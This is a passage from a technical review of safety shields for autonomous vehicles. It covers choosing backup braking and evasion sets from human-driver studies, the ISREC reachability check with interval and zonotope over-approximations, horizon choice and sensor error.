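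To save time, the program represents her body as several simple shapes and checks each one separately, even though together they might cover everywhere the drone could go. Schaefer and colleagues therefore use the later steps as a look-ahead and base the proof on the next step, where the check is exact. The proof also assumes that measurements are perfect and that the planner can always find an action that satisfies the constraint. They report that the drone avoided collisions despite imperfect forecasts, while comparison methods based on barriers or predictions did not.

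Cheng and colleagues recommend replacing probabilistic bounds on people's behaviour with contracts, which are rules that people must always obey. For example, a contract might forbid a driver from pretending to yield to a merging car and then speeding up to hit it. The assumptions of Inala and colleagues have this form, since they rule out some behaviour entirely and assign no probabilities to the rest.

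Checking whether people keep such a rule still takes statistical evidence, but less than learning a bound does. To be 95 per cent confident that drivers break a fixed rule in fewer than one in $10^8$ ten-second stretches, an observer needs about 300 million independent stretches without a violation. At 30 metres per second, that is about 90 million kilometres, a tiny fraction of the trillions that Cheng and colleagues project, because the observer has nothing to fit. But most of that driving would provide little evidence about Assumption III.3, which applies only when a driver has no plan that she is sure is safe. This is rare in ordinary traffic.

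## Choosing the evasive actions to rely on

The designer must choose the actions in the human backup action set before anyone can test whether drivers satisfy Assumption III.3, and must also choose the robot backup action, which Assumption III.2 requires the person to anticipate. Inala and colleagues leave both choices to intuition about what drivers expect and do, with traffic rules as a guide. Research on emergency driving can replace some of that intuition.

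### Which way to err

It is safe to assume that the person anticipates fewer robot actions than she really does, because the proof uses only the backup action. The safe error for the human backup set is to make it too large, because the robot then only prepares for some actions that she never takes.

The opposite errors are dangerous. If the designer picks hard braking as the robot's backup action and the person doesn't anticipate it, she may follow so closely that the braking causes a crash. If the human backup set omits an action she takes, the robot may enter states from which that action leads to a collision.

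Caution slows the robot in both cases. Drivers are more likely to anticipate gentle braking than hard braking, but a robot travelling at 10 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and only 12.5 metres at 4 metres per second squared. A robot that relies on gentle braking therefore has to pass up gaps in traffic that it could otherwise use.

A larger human backup set slows the robot's progress because the robot must be safe against every sequence of actions from that set. Suppose a driver at 15 metres per second brakes in a straight line at 4 metres per second squared or harder. She stops within about 28 metres and needs only a strip of road as wide as her car. If the set also lets her veer up to 10 degrees to either side, she may end up nearly 5 metres off her line, so the robot can no longer count on the next lane being free. Halving the minimum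 braking rate doubles the length of road she may need.

The designer can enlarge the set of evasive actions only so far. The robot's check requires both vehicles to come to rest, so every action in the set has to slow a moving driver down. If the set included holding a constant speed, the driver could do that indefinitely, so no state in which she was moving would pass the check, however far away she was. The robot would then always brake.

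For their main experiments, Inala and colleagues chose

$$u_R^0 = (0, -1), \qquad \mathcal{U}_H^0 = \left\{(\phi, a) : \phi \in \left[-\tfrac{\pi}{10}, \tfrac{\pi}{10}\right],\ a \in \left[-1, -\tfrac{1}{2}\right]\right\},$$

where the first number in each pair is the steering angle and the second the acceleration. The robot brakes at 1 without steering. The person brakes at between 1/2 and 1 while steering by up to π/10, or 18 degrees, either way. They give no units for the accelerations, but the ratio shows that the person may need twice the robot's distance to stop from the same speed.

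The upper limit of 1 on the person's braking is questionable, since a driver who stops abruptly in front of the robot can be as dangerous as one who stops slowly behind it. Inala and colleagues drop that limit in the appendix, where they explain how they compute reachable sets, and allow any braking at or above the minimum rate, which is more cautious.

They tuned the values for both choices to be "as aggressive as possible" while keeping the robot safe around simulated people. They suggest that a designer could instead use more conservative values or tune them on data from real drivers.

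### When the robot should not simply brake

Stopping is dangerous in a live motorway lane and often illegal in the middle of an intersection. Inala and colleagues therefore tried two other backup actions for the robot, both with simulated people.

In the first scenario, the robot is driving on a two-lane highway and a person is merging from a ramp. The backup action is to pull over to the shoulder, so the steering depends on where the robot is. With this action available, a planner that otherwise ignored people was safe in every run. It also reached its goal significantly faster than a planner that heavily penalized collisions and assumed the person would keep a constant velocity.

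The second variant is a left turn across oncoming traffic, with a zone where the robot must not stop. Inside the zone, the backup action is to keep driving and brake only after clearing the intersection. Both this version and the original, whose backup action is to brake wherever the robot is, were safe in every run. The new version never stopped in the intersection but took slightly longer to reach its goal.

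Changing the backup action also changes what the person must anticipate. A driver on the ramp has to allow for a robot that moves across the road as it slows, and an oncoming driver has to allow for one that keeps crossing in front of her. The simulations can't test whether real drivers do this, because the simulated people anticipate nothing and move according to forces that push them away from obstacles.

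Indirect evidence suggests that drivers mostly anticipate lawful manoeuvres. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) built a simulated driver that expects other vehicles to follow norms such as staying in lane and giving way. Without this expectation, the simulated driver reacted earlier to a car that failed to give way and avoided nearly every collision, whereas many real drivers in the same situation crashed. This suggests that people give little weight to manoeuvres that break the rules until they see one begin, so a sudden swerve would be a poor backup action for a robot.

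Braking without steering can also fail when another vehicle enters the lane. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports tests in which an oncoming car encroached on an automated vehicle's lane. The automated vehicle braked but made no measurable sideways movement in any of the 153 runs, and 109 runs ended in a collision. Schumann and colleagues found a similar problem when they removed their simulated driver's usual reaction delay. The driver stopped before it was clear which side was safe. Because a stationary car cannot move sideways, a vehicle that only partly entered the lane still hit it.

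A driver who keeps heading towards a braking robot violates the assumptions of Inala and colleagues, so these collisions don't contradict their guarantee. But drivers sometimes drift across the centre line, and a designer may want the robot to steer away from them even without a proof that the manoeuvre is safe.

### What drivers do when a crash is close

According to the review in *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022), braking is the most common response in both simulator studies and naturalistic studies, which record everyday driving. In *Driving-Simulator-Based Test on the Effectiveness of Auditory Red-Light Running Vehicle Warning System*, drivers encountered a car running a red light, some after an audible warning. They braked in 216 of 250 encounters (86 per cent). In the other 34 they accelerated or did not react, and either response would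 violate Assumption III.3 if the driver had no acceptable plan.

Drivers in real crashes did worse. *Crashing Left vs. Right* uses data from SHRP2, a large American naturalistic driving study. In 96 crashes on the left side of the participant's vehicle, 33 per cent of drivers braked and skidded, 26 per cent braked and steered right, and 26 per cent did not react. These figures include more than encounters between drivers, since about a fifth of the crashes involved an animal.

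A designer would like to know how often drivers evade when a crash is imminent, but neither crash nor near-crash records give that rate. Crash records leave out everyone who evaded successfully, which inflates the share who did nothing. Near-crash records inflate the share who evaded. In *A Method for Vehicle Collision Risk Assessment through Inferring Driver's Braking Actions* (2020), nearly all the near-crashes involved hard braking, but an event counted as a near-crash only if the driver made a rapid evasive manoeuvre, so a driver who did nothing and was lucky would not appear in the data. Simulator experiments avoid both biases by exposing everyone to the same threat, though participants know that they cannot get hurt.

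Steering is common too. In *Driver Response to Right Turning Path Intrusions at Signalized Intersections* (Ziraldo, Attalla and colleagues, 2020), 107 drivers in a simulator met a car that turned right into their lane, and about half of them swerved. Those who swerved reacted more slowly on average but did not have significantly more collisions. Riexinger and Gabler (2018), in *A Preliminary Characterisation of Driver Manoeuvres in Road Departure Crashes*, used event data recorders and found that steering is the most common evasive action when cars leave the road.

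The direction in which drivers steer is partly predictable. *Interaction of oculomotor and manual behavior* cites studies in which drivers tended to swerve in the direction the obstacle was moving, and others in which they braked even where steering might have worked better. In a simulator study, the US road safety agency NHTSA found that drivers tend to brake and steer together and sometimes steer too much. A backup set that allows only straight braking would therefore leave out what many drivers do, and one with a narrow steering range might too.

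Inala and colleagues chose a set that allows steering only together with braking, so it excludes swerving at full speed. Adding that action permanently would cause the same problem as adding constant speed. The designer could instead allow it for the first second or two and require braking after that.

Drivers also need to know where the other vehicle is going. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Looking for an out*, using a simulator at Leeds in which an oncoming car steered towards the participant's lane. Schumann and colleagues report the results for 21 or 22 drivers in each of three variants. When the car crossed at a sharp angle, most drivers avoided it by steering towards the opposite lane. When it only partly entered their lane, they typically steered towards the shoulder. When it came straight at them at an intermediate angle, most collided with it, although they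 had the same amount of time in all three variants. Johnson and colleagues attribute the collisions to uncertainty about the other car's path, which left drivers without a clear way to avoid it.

A robot can reduce that uncertainty by acting in a way that is easy to interpret, and few manoeuvres are easier to interpret than slowing down in a straight line. This is a good argument for the backup action that Inala and colleagues chose, even though it performed poorly against oncoming cars.

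### How fast they react and how hard they brake

According to *SAVeD* (2025), reaction times in earlier studies typically ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 seconds for braking and from 0.6 to 1.2 seconds for steering, but these figures come mainly from controlled experiments or simulators.

Reaction time also varies with urgency. *Driver response times to turn-in-path events* (Dinakar, Muttart and colleagues, 2026) examined 259 crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2 in which another vehicle turned into the driver's path. Drivers reacted faster when they had less time before contact, and age and gender made no significant difference.

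The measured delay depends on when timing starts. In one example from Schumann and colleagues, the simulated driver travels at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds behind a car that brakes hard. She takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to conclude that her current plan won't work, and 0.2 to move her foot to the brake, for a total of 1.4 seconds. In the Leeds experiment, real drivers typically took 3.5 to 4.5 seconds, counted from the moment the oncoming car began to leave its lane, when it wasn't yet obvious that the car would keep coming.

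The designer should measure the person's reaction time from the moment the robot's action leaves that person without an acceptable plan. The person may not notice this at once, so the usual figure of about a second is probably too short.

Many real crashes allow even less time than that. *Evaluation of intersection crashes using naturalistic driving data* (Galloway, Bareiss and colleagues, 2023) estimated the time to collision from the moment one vehicle entered the intersection without the right of way. The median was 1.44 seconds when a car turned left across oncoming traffic, and 1.35 seconds when the vehicles came from crossing directions. A driver who needs 1.3 seconds to start braking would have almost no time left to slow down. A robot turning left therefore has to leave enough room before it commits to the turn.

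Estimates of how hard drivers brake vary widely. *Why Do Drivers' Collision Avoidance Maneuvers Tend to Cause SUVs to Sideslip* cites work in which drivers braked at more than 4.5 metres per second squared for unexpected obstacles but rarely at more than 6. Riexinger and Gabler found an average of 0.41 g, or about 4 metres per second squared, in cars leaving the road. In *Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios* (2025), the mean maximum deceleration was between 7.9 and 9.2 metres per second squared. Part of the gap arises because drivers' peak braking is harder than their average braking.

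An average is the wrong number for the backup set, because the robot has to be safe around people who brake weakly. One mean in the 2025 study was 7.92 metres per second squared, with a spread of 2.33. If that spread is a standard deviation and the values follow a bell curve, roughly one driver in 40 never braked harder than about 3.3. Drivers also brake less hard when a situation looks less urgent, so they will often brake gently behind a robot that slows gently. A minimum of 2 or 3 seems defensible for cars on a dry road, and a wet road would need a lower one.

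### Adding the delay to the model

The person in the model chooses her action again after every robot action, so with time steps of 0.1 seconds she can respond within 0.1 seconds, which is faster than any real driver can. A real driver's slower reaction does little harm while she is following an acceptable plan, but it matters once she has no acceptable plan left and has to evade immediately.

Inala and colleagues say they assume a reasonable time for the person to brake, and they want the robot to brake gradually so that a driver behind has time to respond. However, in their calculation, the person brakes from the first step.

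A designer can correct this by letting the backup set change over time, an extension that Inala and colleagues describe as easy. For the first 15 steps of 0.1 seconds each, the set would contain everything the driver might still be doing, and after that only braking. The driver travelling at 15 metres per second, who brakes at 4 metres per second squared, needs 28 metres to stop if she brakes immediately. She needs 51 metres if she first holds her speed for 1.5 seconds, and 65 metres if she spends that time accelerating at 2 metres per second squared.

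Another option is to put the delay into the dynamics $f_H$, so that each action takes effect 15 steps after the driver chooses it. The joint state must then include the actions she has chosen but not yet carried out. This describes a driver who knows how slow she is and plans accordingly, so it fits someone whose foot takes time to reach the pedal better than someone who has not noticed the danger.

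A lower braking rate can also replace the delay, but a given rate is equivalent at only one speed. At 15 metres per second, waiting 1.5 seconds and then braking at 4 metres per second squared covers the same distance as braking immediately at 2.2 metres per second squared. At 5 metres per second, the equivalent rate is only 1.2 metres per second squared. A single rate low enough for slow traffic would make the robot very cautious in fast traffic.

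None of these corrections covers a driver who never reacts. In an intersection experiment with 26 drivers, one of those that Schumann and colleagues used, about 10 per cent collided without any noticeable reaction, perhaps because they were distracted. Other drivers cannot react because they have a medical emergency at the wheel. *Factors Influencing Multi-vehicle Collisions Following Sudden Fatal Health Problems in Drivers* examined 68 collisions that followed fatal emergencies of this kind, 37 per cent at more than 40 kilometres per hour.

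*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a car driving the wrong way towards a Waymo robot car late at night. Waymo simulated what would have happened if the robot had kept control, assuming that the other driver was too impaired or tired to respond. In the simulation, the robot braked fully and stopped in its lane, and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour. Safety modulo fault gives no guarantee in such a case. The designer can still make the robot get out of the way of a driver who shows no sign of slowing, as an extra precaution that the proof does not cover.

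### People on foot

The method needs different backup sets for pedestrians. Unlike a driver, who keeps moving when she freezes, a pedestrian who freezes usually stands still, so her reaction can belong to a backup set that requires her to stop. A pedestrian looking at her phone keeps walking, so she is outside the set, just like an inattentive driver.

A person on foot can also step sideways or back, which a car cannot do, so her set has to include more directions, but it covers much less ground. If she walks at 1.5 metres per second, takes a second to react and stops within another half metre, she stays inside a circle with a radius of 2 metres. With the same reaction time, the driver at 15 metres per second needs 43 metres to stop.

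Pedestrians have some reason to expect braking as the robot's backup action. *How Do Human-Driven Vehicles Avoid Pedestrians in Interactive Environments?* analysed 98 encounters on a campus with slow traffic. The driver slowed down in 61 per cent of them and braked severely in 16 per cent. The study measured the cars' braking, but a designer would also need to know what the pedestrians did when a car did not slow down.

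## Checking that both sides can still stop

Once the designer has chosen the backup actions, the robot can use them to test each action its planner proposes. Before acting, it works out where the action would leave the robot and the person. It then checks that both could still stop safely from there, the robot by taking its backup action and the person by taking any actions from her backup set.

### Safe equilibrium and recoverable states

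Inala and colleagues define a safe stop through the safe equilibrium state, which is a joint state $x$ with

$$x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{and} \quad x = f(x, u_R^0, u_H) \ \text{ for every } u_H \in \mathcal{U}_H^0,$$

where $f$ combines one move by each party. Such a state is safe and does not change while both sides keep taking backup actions, so it stays safe for as long as they do. $\mathcal{X}_{\text{eq}}$ is the set of all these states.

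For two cars, $\mathcal{X}_{\text{eq}}$ contains the states in which both are at rest and far enough apart. This relies on two features of the car model. In their draft, Inala and colleagues assume that cars cannot go backwards, because otherwise a stationary car that kept braking would start to reverse. A car's heading also changes at a rate proportional to its speed, so turning the wheel of a stationary car has no effect.

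A robot that had to remain in equilibrium could never set off, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) points out. It therefore also needs to use states from which it can get back to equilibrium. A state $x'$, in which the robot has just moved, is recoverable if the following holds for every sequence of actions from $\mathcal{U}_H^0$, with the robot taking $u_R^0$ throughout:

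$$x'_t,\, x_t \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}} \ \text{ for } t = 0, \dots, k, \quad \text{and} \quad x_k \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{eq}}.$$

The number of steps $k$ is the horizon, which the designer chooses.

*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) defined a driving state as recoverable if the robot could brake safely to a stop. Inala and colleagues also require the person to stop, whichever of her backup actions she takes. One safe sequence of actions for her is not enough, because the robot cannot tell which actions she will choose.

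### The check step by step

Inala and colleagues call the check ISREC. If $\hat{\pi}_R$ is the robot's planner and $x$ the current state, the check begins at $x' = f_R(x, \hat{\pi}_R(x))$, the state just after the proposed action. It then follows a set of states forward in time:

1. Start with the set $X_0 = \{x'\}$, which contains only that state.
2. If $X_t$ contains any unsafe state, return "false".
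3. Otherwise compute the next set, $X_{t+1} = F(X_t, \{u_R^0\}, \mathcal{U}_H^0)$, which allows for the robot's backup action and every action in the human backup set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $X_k$ has been computed.
5. Return "true" if every state in $X_k$ is a safe equilibrium state, and "false" otherwise.

If the result is "false", the robot takes its backup action instead of the proposed one.

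The printed algorithm differs only at $t = 0$, where it uses a robot action $u_R$ that it never defines. This seems to be left over from the draft, where the check began before the robot's move and so had to apply the proposed action first. In the later version, the check begins after that move, and the definition of a recoverable state requires the backup action from then on.

Earlier checks of this kind usually simulated the backup policy for $N$ steps and looked at where it ended, as *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes. This needs no sets, and it is enough when the backup policy leads to only one future. But a person with a whole set of backup actions has infinitely many possible futures. Even with only five actions to choose from, fifty steps would give about $10^{35}$ sequences. ISREC computes with sets to cover all the possible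 futures at once.

### Why the errors go only one way

The function $F$ does not have to be exact. It only has to satisfy

$$f(x, u_R, u_H) \in F(X, U_R, U_H) \quad \text{for all } x \in X,\ u_R \in U_R,\ u_H \in U_H,$$

so that its result contains every state that could really come next, and perhaps others. This makes it an over-approximation. The technique of running a system on simplified descriptions of whole sets is called abstract interpretation.

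The true starting state is in $X_0$. If the true state at step $t$ is in $X_t$, the condition on $F$ guarantees that the next state is in $X_{t+1}$, so every real trajectory stays inside the computed sets. If those sets contain only safe states and the last contains only equilibrium states, every real trajectory stays safe and ends at an equilibrium. A state that passes the check is therefore recoverable.

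The check can fail even when the real system would have been safe, because $X_t$ may contain an unsafe state that no sequence of actions can reach. A poor choice of $F$ therefore makes the robot brake more often than necessary, but it never lets an unrecoverable state pass the check.

This argument has a small gap, because the definition requires safety after each party's move, while the check covers one set per round of moves. The state after the person has moved but before the robot has moved might belong to none of the sets. The $F$ that Inala and colleagues use avoids this problem because its position ranges only grow, so each set includes the robot's previous position together with the person's new one. A designer who replaces $F$ with something tighter should also test the in-between states.

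### Two cars in a line

As a simple example of the check's effect, suppose time is continuous and the robot drives ahead of a person on a straight road, both at 10 metres per second. The robot's backup action is to brake at 4 metres per second squared, and every action in the human backup set brakes at 2 or more.

The robot stops in $10^2/(2 \times 4) = 12.5$ metres. The person stops in at most $10^2/(2 \times 2) = 25$ metres. If she brakes as weakly as the set allows, she moves faster than the robot until she stops, so the gap shrinks until then. The initial gap must therefore be at least $25 - 12.5 = 12.5$ metres plus the safety distance $d_{\text{safe}}$. If she brakes harder, a smaller initial gap is enough.

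This is a difference between two stopping distances, like the RSS distance, but here the robot is the car in front and the designer has chosen how hard it brakes. If the robot brakes at only 2 metres per second squared, the person never has to brake harder than the robot does, and no gap beyond $d_{\text{safe}}$ is needed.

The required gap also depends on her reaction time. If she takes one second to react, which is close to typical measured reaction times, she travels another 10 metres at 10 metres per second before braking. The gap then has to be 22.5 metres plus $d_{\text{safe}}$ if the robot brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and 10 metres plus $d_{\text{safe}}$ if it brakes at 2. If her backup set allowed her to keep driving, no finite gap would be enough.

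When the person is in front, the worst case is the hardest braking in her backup set. If that set has no limit on braking, as in the appendix of Inala and colleagues' paper, the robot must allow for her stopping almost on the spot. It then needs its full stopping distance of 12.5 metres plus $d_{\text{safe}}$, or 25 metres plus $d_{\text{safe}}$ if it brakes at 2 m/s². Braking more gently therefore reduces the gap the robot needs behind it but increases the gap it needs in front. A check that used only one typical human action would get one of the two cases wrong.

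### The interval rules

For their driving example, Inala and colleagues describe each set by a lower and an upper limit on every number in the state. The result is a box. With the length of a time step written as $\tau$, the rules for each car are

$$
\begin{aligned}
x &: [\,x_{\min} - v_{\max}\tau,\ \ x_{\max} + v_{\max}\tau\,] \\
y &: [\,y_{\min} - v_{\max}\tau,\ \ y_{\max} + v_{\max}\tau\,] \\
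v &: [\,\max\{v_{\min} + a_{\min}\tau,\, 0\},\ \ \max\{v_{\max} + a_{\max}\tau,\, 0\}\,] \\
\theta &: [\,-\theta_{\max} - v_{\max}\phi_{\max}\tau,\ \ \theta_{\max} + v_{\max}\phi_{\max}\tau\,]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$ are the acceleration limits, both negative for a braking car, and $\phi_{\max}$ is the steering limit. The speed rule cuts off at zero because cars do not reverse.

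In the example, the person's speed can initially be anything up to 10, and this upper limit falls by 0.2 with each 0.1-second step. The range of her possible positions grows by 1 metre at each end in the first step, by 0.98 metres in the second, and so on until the upper limit on her speed reaches zero after 50 steps.

These rules satisfy the condition on $F$ because a car cannot move farther in a step than its top speed allows. Applying them takes only a few additions and comparisons per car, so even fifty steps take almost no time to compute.

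However, the position rules ignore the heading. A car travelling along the road might, as far as the calculation is concerned, be travelling backwards along it or straight across it. When the robot has stopped, its range extends 12.5 metres either side of where it began, although it can only have moved forwards. The person's range extends 25 metres either side. To keep the two ranges apart, the gap must be 12.5 + 25 = 37.5 metres plus $d_{\text{safe}}$, three times the exact figure. (With steps of 0.1 seconds it comes to 38.5, because the model moves each car at the speed it had when the step began.)

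The error also reverses the effect of the robot's braking rate:

| Robot's backup braking (m/s²) | Gap needed beyond $d_{\text{safe}}$, exact (m) | Gap needed beyond $d_{\text{safe}}$, interval rules (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 8 | 18.75 | 31.25 |

In the exact calculation, gentler braking by the robot leaves the person behind it more room. With the interval rules, it only gives the robot's interval of possible positions more time to grow in both directions. A designer who tuned the backup action using these rules would find that harder braking lets the robot drive more freely, but the person is less likely to anticipate harder braking.

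The same 37.5 metres applies in every direction along the axes. Two cars that have just passed each other still need it, even though they are moving apart, and a car in the next lane needs it even if it stays in that lane.

On a straight road, the simple remedy is to grow each car's range only forwards, which is valid if both headings are known to point along the road. The robot's position is also known exactly, because its backup action is a single action. The rear edge of its range moves forward by 12.5 metres, and the required gap falls back to 12.5 metres plus $d_{\text{safe}}$. This works less well once the person can steer, because the range of possible headings widens with each step. After it passes 90 degrees to either side, the position range must grow backwards again.

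Mitsch and colleagues had a similar problem with their safe distance, which they say "grossly overapproximates" the robot's path by a box. A robot that covers 4 metres by driving twice round a circle never gets more than 0.64 metres from its starting point, yet the box required 4 metres. They added a second condition based on the distance between the obstacle and the circle, and proved that the robot is safe if either condition holds. ISREC allows the same approach. Since a state is recoverable if it passes the check with any one valid $F$, the robot can try the boxes first, which take less computation, and compute a tighter $F$ only if they fail.

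### Tighter sets and what they cost

Suppose the person is driving along a road at 45 degrees to the coordinate axes and may stop anywhere in the next 25 metres. The smallest axis-aligned box containing all her possible positions is a square with sides of 17.7 metres, and two of its corners lie 12.5 metres off the road.

A zonotope can lie along the road. It consists of a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_1, \dots, g_p$ called generators, and contains every point

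$$c + \alpha_1 g_1 + \dots + \alpha_p g_p, \qquad -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1.$$

For the driver on the diagonal road, one generator 12.5 metres long that points along the road gives the line exactly, and a short second one could allow for sideways movement. A polytope is the set of points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so it can have any flat-sided shape without dents. As *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) notes, boxes are a special case of zonotopes, which are a special case of polytopes.

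If the dynamics are linear, moving a zonotope forward one step takes two operations. The first multiplies its centre and generators by a matrix. The second is a Minkowski sum, which adds every possible effect of the next action to every point in the set. For zonotopes, this only requires adding the centres and joining the two lists of generators.

The lists of generators therefore get longer. If the joint state of two cars starts as a box with eight generators, and the person's braking and steering add two at each step, the set has 108 generators after fifty steps. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) calls this growth computationally critical when the sum is repeated. The usual remedy is order reduction, which replaces the set with a little larger one that has fewer generators. The new set contains the old one, so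 it is still an over-approximation.

To confirm that two cars stay apart, the program also has to find out how far a set extends. If there is one direction in which the sets for the two positions are at least $d_{\text{safe}}$ apart, the cars are safe at that step. Wetzlinger and Althoff (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, list how the computing time of such operations grows, for a state with $n$ numbers:

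| Type of set | Applying a matrix | Finding how far the set extends in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Polytope with $h$ inequalities | $hn^2$ | $h^{3.5}$ |
| Zonotope with $\gamma$ generators | $n^2\gamma$ | $n\gamma$ |
| Constrained zonotope with $\gamma$ generators | $n^2\gamma$ | $\gamma^{3.5}$ |

A constrained zonotope adds linear equations that the numbers $\alpha_i$ must satisfy, so it can represent any bounded polytope. As the last column shows, going from 8 generators to 108 multiplies the time by 13.5 for a zonotope and by about 9,000 for a constrained zonotope. The increase is larger for the constrained zonotope because the program has to solve an optimisation problem each time. *Sparsity-Promoting Reachability Analysis and Optimization of Constrained Zonotopes* (2025) likewise notes that these sets take little computation to build but often a lot to analyse.

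Describing a polytope by its corners instead of its inequalities works less well when the state has many variables. A box in eight dimensions has 16 faces but 256 corners, and *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) says that the corner description often limits the analysis to systems with few state variables.

The car model adds another difficulty because the term $v\cos\theta$ makes it nonlinear. The positions that a steering car can reach form a curved shape, so any convex set that encloses them also includes unreachable positions on the hollow side. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kochdumper and Bak, 2023) points out that the exact reachable set cannot be computed in general, so the practical aim is a tight enclosure.

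Measured times vary enormously:

- Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, simulated a single backup manoeuvre at each check, with no set of human actions. In two simulated scenarios the check took 1.3 and 2.6 milliseconds on average.
- *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) reports about 0.1 seconds on a real vehicle's computers to compute reachable sets for the next 3 seconds.
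- *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) took 64 seconds to prove one planned path safe among six vehicles, allowing for disturbances and measurement errors.

A robot that makes ten decisions a second could easily use the first of these methods but couldn't use the last. The vehicle in the second is borderline. Its computation time grew linearly with the look-ahead, so at that rate, looking ahead the 5 seconds that the person needs to stop would take about 0.17 seconds, though a newer processor would probably be faster.

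Another option is an algorithm that keeps improving its answer for as long as it runs. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes one that works in real time on small embedded processors. Such an algorithm suits ISREC well if every unfinished answer is already an over-approximation. The robot can then go ahead as soon as an answer passes the check, and it brakes if none has passed by the time it has to act.

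### Choosing the horizon

The horizon $k$ has to be long enough for the slowest permitted stop. In the example, the robot stops after 2.5 seconds and the person after at most 5, so $k$ must be at least 50 with steps of 0.1 seconds. A one-second reaction delay raises this minimum to 60. At 30 metres per second the person needs 15 seconds, or 150 steps. If $k$ is too small, the last set still contains moving cars, so the check fails wherever the cars are. The robot stays safe but never gets past the point where it has to brake.

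The only drawback of making $k$ larger than necessary is extra computing time. Once both parties reach equilibrium they stay there, so a state that is recoverable within 50 steps is also recoverable within 60. Kim and colleagues make the more general point that a longer backup horizon enlarges the set of states from which the backup manoeuvre is known to work.

The opposite happens in other planners. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) also sets the horizon by the time the robot needs to reach a safe state, but finds that checks fail more often with longer horizons because the areas that other vehicles might occupy keep growing. A gentle stop is more comfortable for passengers but takes longer, so the planner has to fall back on it more often. In ISREC, the area the person might occupy stops growing once she has stopped, which is a large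 benefit of assuming that she evades.

Requiring a full stop is stricter than necessary. Kim and colleagues accept any set of states in which the robot can remain safely, such as a recess at the side of a corridor while an obstacle goes by. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) likewise requires the robot to return to such a set within a fixed number of steps, even though the robot has to learn its own dynamics. The designer would also have to specify what a person nearby does while the robot waits, and the simplest assumption is that the person has stopped too.

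A longer horizon also doesn't help when stopping is the wrong thing to do. Suppose the robot is crossing a junction at 5 metres per second and needs 4 more metres to clear it, which would take 0.8 seconds if it drove on. A driver on the other road is 20 metres away at 10 metres per second, so she would arrive after 2 seconds, when the robot had already cleared the junction. But if the robot brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it stops after 3.1 metres, still in her path. She may need 25 metres to stop, so the check fails for every $k$.

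Kim and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of judging safety by the backup manoeuvre. They recommend a method that also checks whether the robot could safely switch to its backup later. This requires a forecast of how the obstacle will move until then. The human backup set does not provide one, because a driver who still has an acceptable plan may do many things other than brake.

### Sensor error

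ISREC starts from a single state, as if the robot knew exactly where everyone was and how fast they were moving. The algorithm needs little change to drop this assumption, because $F$ already works on sets and $X_0$ can contain every state consistent with the measurements. Lin and colleagues likewise include measurement error when they predict where other traffic could go.

In the example, suppose the sensors may be wrong by up to 0.5 metres about the gap and 0.5 metres per second about the person's speed. She might then be travelling at 10.5 metres per second and need 27.6 metres to stop. The required gap rises from 12.5 metres to about 15.6, with the speed error adding 2.6 metres and the gap error adding 0.5. At 30 metres per second, the same speed error would add 7.6 metres, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

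Mitsch and colleagues proved that a robot stays passively safe when its safe distance includes allowances of this kind for its own position and speed. They also considered brakes that deliver only part of the force the controller asks for, as on a slippery floor. If each car in the example might get 70 to 100 per cent of its normal braking, the worst case is that the robot brakes fully while the person brakes at 1.4 metres per second squared. She then needs 35.7 metres to stop, and the gap must be 23.2 metres plus $d_{\text{safe}}$. A robot that assumed its own brakes were weak would underestimate this gap, because when the robot is in front, braking less hard gives her more room to stop.

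The allowances must be true upper limits. If an error exceeds its limit once in a thousand measurements, the starting set will sometimes exclude the true state, and the proof does not cover what happens next. If a sensor misses the person altogether, the check cannot account for them.

The dynamics model can also be wrong. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* reports how often the computed set contained the car's real position when recorded runs were replayed. The set contained it in 92 per cent of time steps with the smallest starting sets and the longest look-ahead, and in about 99 per cent at best. The sets are useful for a car whose path the model predicts that well, but in the remaining steps $F$ did not over-approximate the real car's motion, so a state that passed the check might not have been recoverable.

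## Overriding the planner and what is then guaranteed

The result of the check determines which action the robot takes. In the algorithm of Inala and colleagues, a planner $\hat{\pi}_R$ proposes an action for the current state $x$, and the robot then follows the rule

$$\pi_R(x) = \begin{cases} \hat{\pi}_R(x) & \text{if } \text{ISREC}\big(f_R(x, \hat{\pi}_R(x))\big) \text{ returns "true"} \\ u_R^0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

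This rule is the shield. An override lasts one time step. The planner then makes a new proposal, so a robot may brake for only a tenth of a second before driving on normally. The planner can be a neural network or a crude program that heads for the goal and ignores people.

### Where shielding came from

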